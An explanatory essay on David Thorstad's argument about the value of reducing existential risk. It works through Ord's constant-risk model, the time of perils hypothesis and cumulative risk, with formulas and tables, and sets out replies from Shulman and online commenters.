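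Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks what range they have in mind, and another reader asks whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. The other benefits of such policies cover their cost, so their break-even baseline is zero. Better protection against cyberattacks might be an example. A government that adopted only such policies would never have to rely on a forecast of extinction. But it would reject a $10 billion policy that halved the risk and had no other benefits. At the official value of a life, rejecting that policy would be right only if the risk were below about four in a million.

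## Does a higher baseline always make a proportional reduction more valuable?

A cost-effectiveness calculation that covers only the next few decades multiplies the absolute reduction in risk by a fixed loss, so halving a 20% risk is worth 167 times as much as halving a 0.12% risk. Some philosophers also count everyone who would have lived in later centuries. The loss then depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived, and people who think the world is very dangerous expect that to be short.

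In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this to challenge two views that often go together: that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, at around 20% a century, and that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. He argues that a higher risk often weakens the case for reducing it, though one might expect the opposite. He had made the same argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In both papers he grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, including that a future with more happy people is better, so the dispute is about arithmetic and facts.

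### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a model that Toby Ord described in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing has value after extinction.

A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

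V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r). The left-hand side is rV, and dividing by r gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, which is the absolute reduction. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then a future worth V, which add up to

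v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The policy therefore adds

fr × v/r = fv

and the baseline has cancelled out. The table works this through for a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

| | Baseline of 20% | Baseline of 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future without the policy | 4v | 832v |
| Loss if extinction happens this century | 5v | 833v |
| Risk this century with the policy | 18% | 0.108% |
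| Absolute reduction | 2 pp | 0.012 pp |
| Value added by the policy | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Compared with somebody whose baseline is 0.12%, somebody whose baseline is 20% thinks that the policy removes 167 times as much probability, but that extinction would destroy 1/167 as much value.

The policy can't add more than v, even if it removes all of this century's risk. Ord, summarizing the model, calls the value of reducing existential risk "large, but not overwhelming". Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. On this model, the action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

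Comparing equal absolute reductions weakens the pessimist's case further, though a defender of the usual view might consider it fairer because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point adds 0.01v/r, which is 0.5v if the baseline is 2% but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Two people who agree about the absolute reduction but not the baseline should therefore disagree about its value, and the one who sees less danger should value it more.

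### One danger among several

In the model, r is the risk of extinction from all causes, but most policies address only one cause. If a policy cuts the risk b from one cause by a fraction f, the absolute reduction is fb and the value added is fbv/r.

Suppose other dangers pose a total risk of 5% a century, and two people disagree about whether engineered pandemics add another 0.1% or another 10%. Halving this century's pandemic risk is worth 0.01v at 0.1% and 0.33v at 10%, so a baseline 100 times higher makes the reduction about 34 times more valuable. A higher baseline for one danger therefore makes a proportional reduction more valuable, but the value rises more slowly as that danger makes up more of the total risk.

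Reducing one extinction risk is worth less when other risks are high, because humanity may go extinct anyway. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%. In one of their models, that risk is between 0.005% and 0.014% a century. Assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, the cost is between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates this cost with a total extinction risk of 20% a century, also assuming that the money helps only in this century, and gets between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1%, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

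### If the danger is temporary

The baseline cancels out in Ord's model because the risk stays constant over time. Many people who think the risk is high believe instead that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from Carl Sagan.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, starting with this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level. Let S be the expected value of the future from the moment the danger ends. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

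fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The part before the plus sign is the value added during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The rest comes from a better chance of reaching safety. It includes (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ because humanity still has to survive the other dangerous centuries. If this century is the only dangerous one, N is 1 and the formula simplifies to

fr(v + S)

This is the absolute reduction multiplied by a loss that doesn't depend on r, as in an ordinary cost-effectiveness calculation.

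The table again uses a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The assumed later risk is 0.01% a century, so S equals 9,999v.

| How long the danger lasts | Value added, baseline of 20% | Value added, baseline of 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 200v | 1.2v |
| 10 centuries | 26.9v | 1.2v |
| 20 centuries | 3.0v | 1.2v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 1.1v |
| For ever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger ends after this century, the policy is worth 167 times as much at the higher baseline. This advantage shrinks the longer the danger lasts, and if it lasts about 25 centuries or more, the policy is worth more at the lower baseline. The policy's value is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the baseline risk per century and N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. For a given N, this is greatest when r is 1/N, so if the danger lasts ten centuries, a proportional reduction raises humanity's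 chance of reaching safety most when the baseline is 10%.

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterwards, it makes sense to give up a great deal to survive until Monday. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

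### Lasting policies, growth and people alive today

Some policies might reduce the risk in later centuries too, for example by founding an institution that survives. If the risk is otherwise constant, cutting it by a fraction f in every century raises the expected value of the future from v/r − v to v/[(1 − f)r] − v, so the value added is

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r

Here the higher baseline makes the policy less valuable. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.56v if the risk is 20% a century and 93v if it is 0.12%, because the safer world has many more centuries to benefit from the cut. Thorstad doubts that anything we do today could have such a lasting effect, since an institution would have to last, or keep producing successors, for millions of years. Removing all risk for the next N centuries, but none after that, is worth only Nv, whatever the baseline.

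If later centuries are worth more than this one, that also makes a proportional reduction more valuable at a lower baseline. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds 0.5v at a baseline of 20% and 83v at a baseline of 0.12%. This is because more of the value lies in the distant future, which somebody with a high baseline doesn't expect humanity to reach.

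Growth that stops has a different effect. It can make the policy far more valuable, but the baseline still hardly matters. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter suggests that humanity might expand very quickly and then level off, with each century worth a billion times as much as this one. If all later centuries were like that and the risk stayed constant, the policy would be worth about 80 million present centuries at a baseline of 20% and 100 million at 0.12%. Thorstad replied that he hadn't modelled this kind of growth.

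The baseline matters again if we count only people who are alive now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. That loss is the same however dangerous later centuries are. Cutting a 20% risk of that loss by a tenth would save an expected 4.9 billion years of life, while cutting a 0.12% risk by a tenth would save 30 million. Both figures are too high if the catastrophe would come later in the century, when many people alive today will already have died, but the ratio between them stays the same. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may justify the cost of some efforts to reduce existential risk, and his argument does little to challenge that justification.

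### One century's risk and the risk over all time

Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk often treat a reduction in the risk over all time as if it were a reduction in the risk this century. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

A risk of 20% a century adds up to 89% over ten centuries. Even 0.12% a century adds up to 70% over a thousand.

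His main example is a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth at least 100 million lives.

The multiplication is valid only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk, so that it gives humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the full billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 1.8 in a million in every century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Starting from 20% a century, this tiny absolute reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires a relative reduction of more than 99.999% in the risk in each of the ten million centuries.

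A policy that lowers risk only this century has a much smaller effect. It lowers cumulative risk by the absolute reduction in this century's risk times the chance of surviving every later century. If later centuries were safe, that chance would be 1 and Bostrom's figure would be right. If the risk is 20% in every century, the loss from extinction this century is 5v, or five billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million.

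Thorstad adds that later generations control most of the cumulative risk, and that we have little power over what they do. To reduce that risk, each of them would have to make sacrifices mainly for people not yet born.

### Will the danger pass?

The most direct reply to Thorstad is that hardly anyone believes in a constant risk of 20%. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six, but only for the period up to 2100. He hopes that humanity will then reach what he calls existential security, a place where the risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*). In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord says that the expected value of reducing a near-term risk is proportional to the whole of humanity's long-term potential, and he prefers to let the risk vary over time instead of holding it constant. Thorstad has agreed that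 his terminology blurs the difference between risk this century and risk in every century. He says one way to read his argument is that people who think the risk is high should probably also believe in a time of perils.

Thorstad doesn't think people who expect existential risk to fall sharply have given good reasons for it. Ord suggests that humanity is like an immature person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* objects that this is too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. Thorstad calculates that if a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its government would have only 20 times as many citizens to care about. That is a weak measure of what unity could achieve, because risk needn't fall in proportion to the number of people a government cares about. An arms race, for example, might stop altogether.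 But Thorstad is right that Ord needs to explain how the risk would fall so far and why it would never rise again.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for several centuries before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

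Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century, so removing it would barely change his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligence or a carefully designed pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. A commenter replied that colonies would have many airlocks and monitor their air closely, which should at least make a pandemic less likely to reach everyone.

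Carl Shulman, who has also studied what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons in *Duration of the time of perils* include cheap detection of dangerous germs and local production that could recover quickly from disruption. He also argues that this fall in risk, which would end the "time of perils", doesn't have to be certain. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that the risk will ever fall close to zero.

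The numbers support them. Suppose somebody with a baseline of 20% gives a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% a century after this one, and a 99% chance that it will never change. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v = 2.1v

which is 21 times what it is worth if the risk is certain to stay constant. With an even chance of safety, it is worth about 100v. Thorstad accepts that a small probability can be enough, but says it has to be the probability of a very specific claim: that the risk will fall soon, fall a long way and stay low for ever. If it falls but flares up again every few centuries, the future is worth much less.

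A different objection is that the risk should seem lower the longer humanity survives, even if nothing about the world changes. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* describes a constant but unknown risk per century, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. Surviving it is evidence that the risk is low, so the chance of extinction in the second century falls to 1/3, and if humanity survives that too, the chance in the third is 1/4. The chances of surviving at least one, two and three centuries are also 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the expected number of centuries survived is the sum of this series, which is infinite.

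Yet this doesn't make a proportional reduction any more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the constant risk is 1% or 90%, so it is also worth 0.1v on average. Nearly all the expected value of the future comes from worlds where the risk is tiny, and cutting a tiny risk by a tenth barely lowers the absolute risk. Another participant in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warns against combining the large reduction in risk from a permanently dangerous world with the long future of a permanently safe one. The objection works only for worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

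Thorstad deliberately leaves out one argument for such a world: advanced AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting a single authority in charge of managing every other risk. One commenter considers this the strongest argument by some way. Another points out that the danger from AI may come only once, because a first superhuman AI that doesn't wipe out humanity can help stop any later AI that would. A policy that cut a one-time 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 200v if the total risk then fell to 0.01% a century, but 2v if AI left other dangers at 1% a century.
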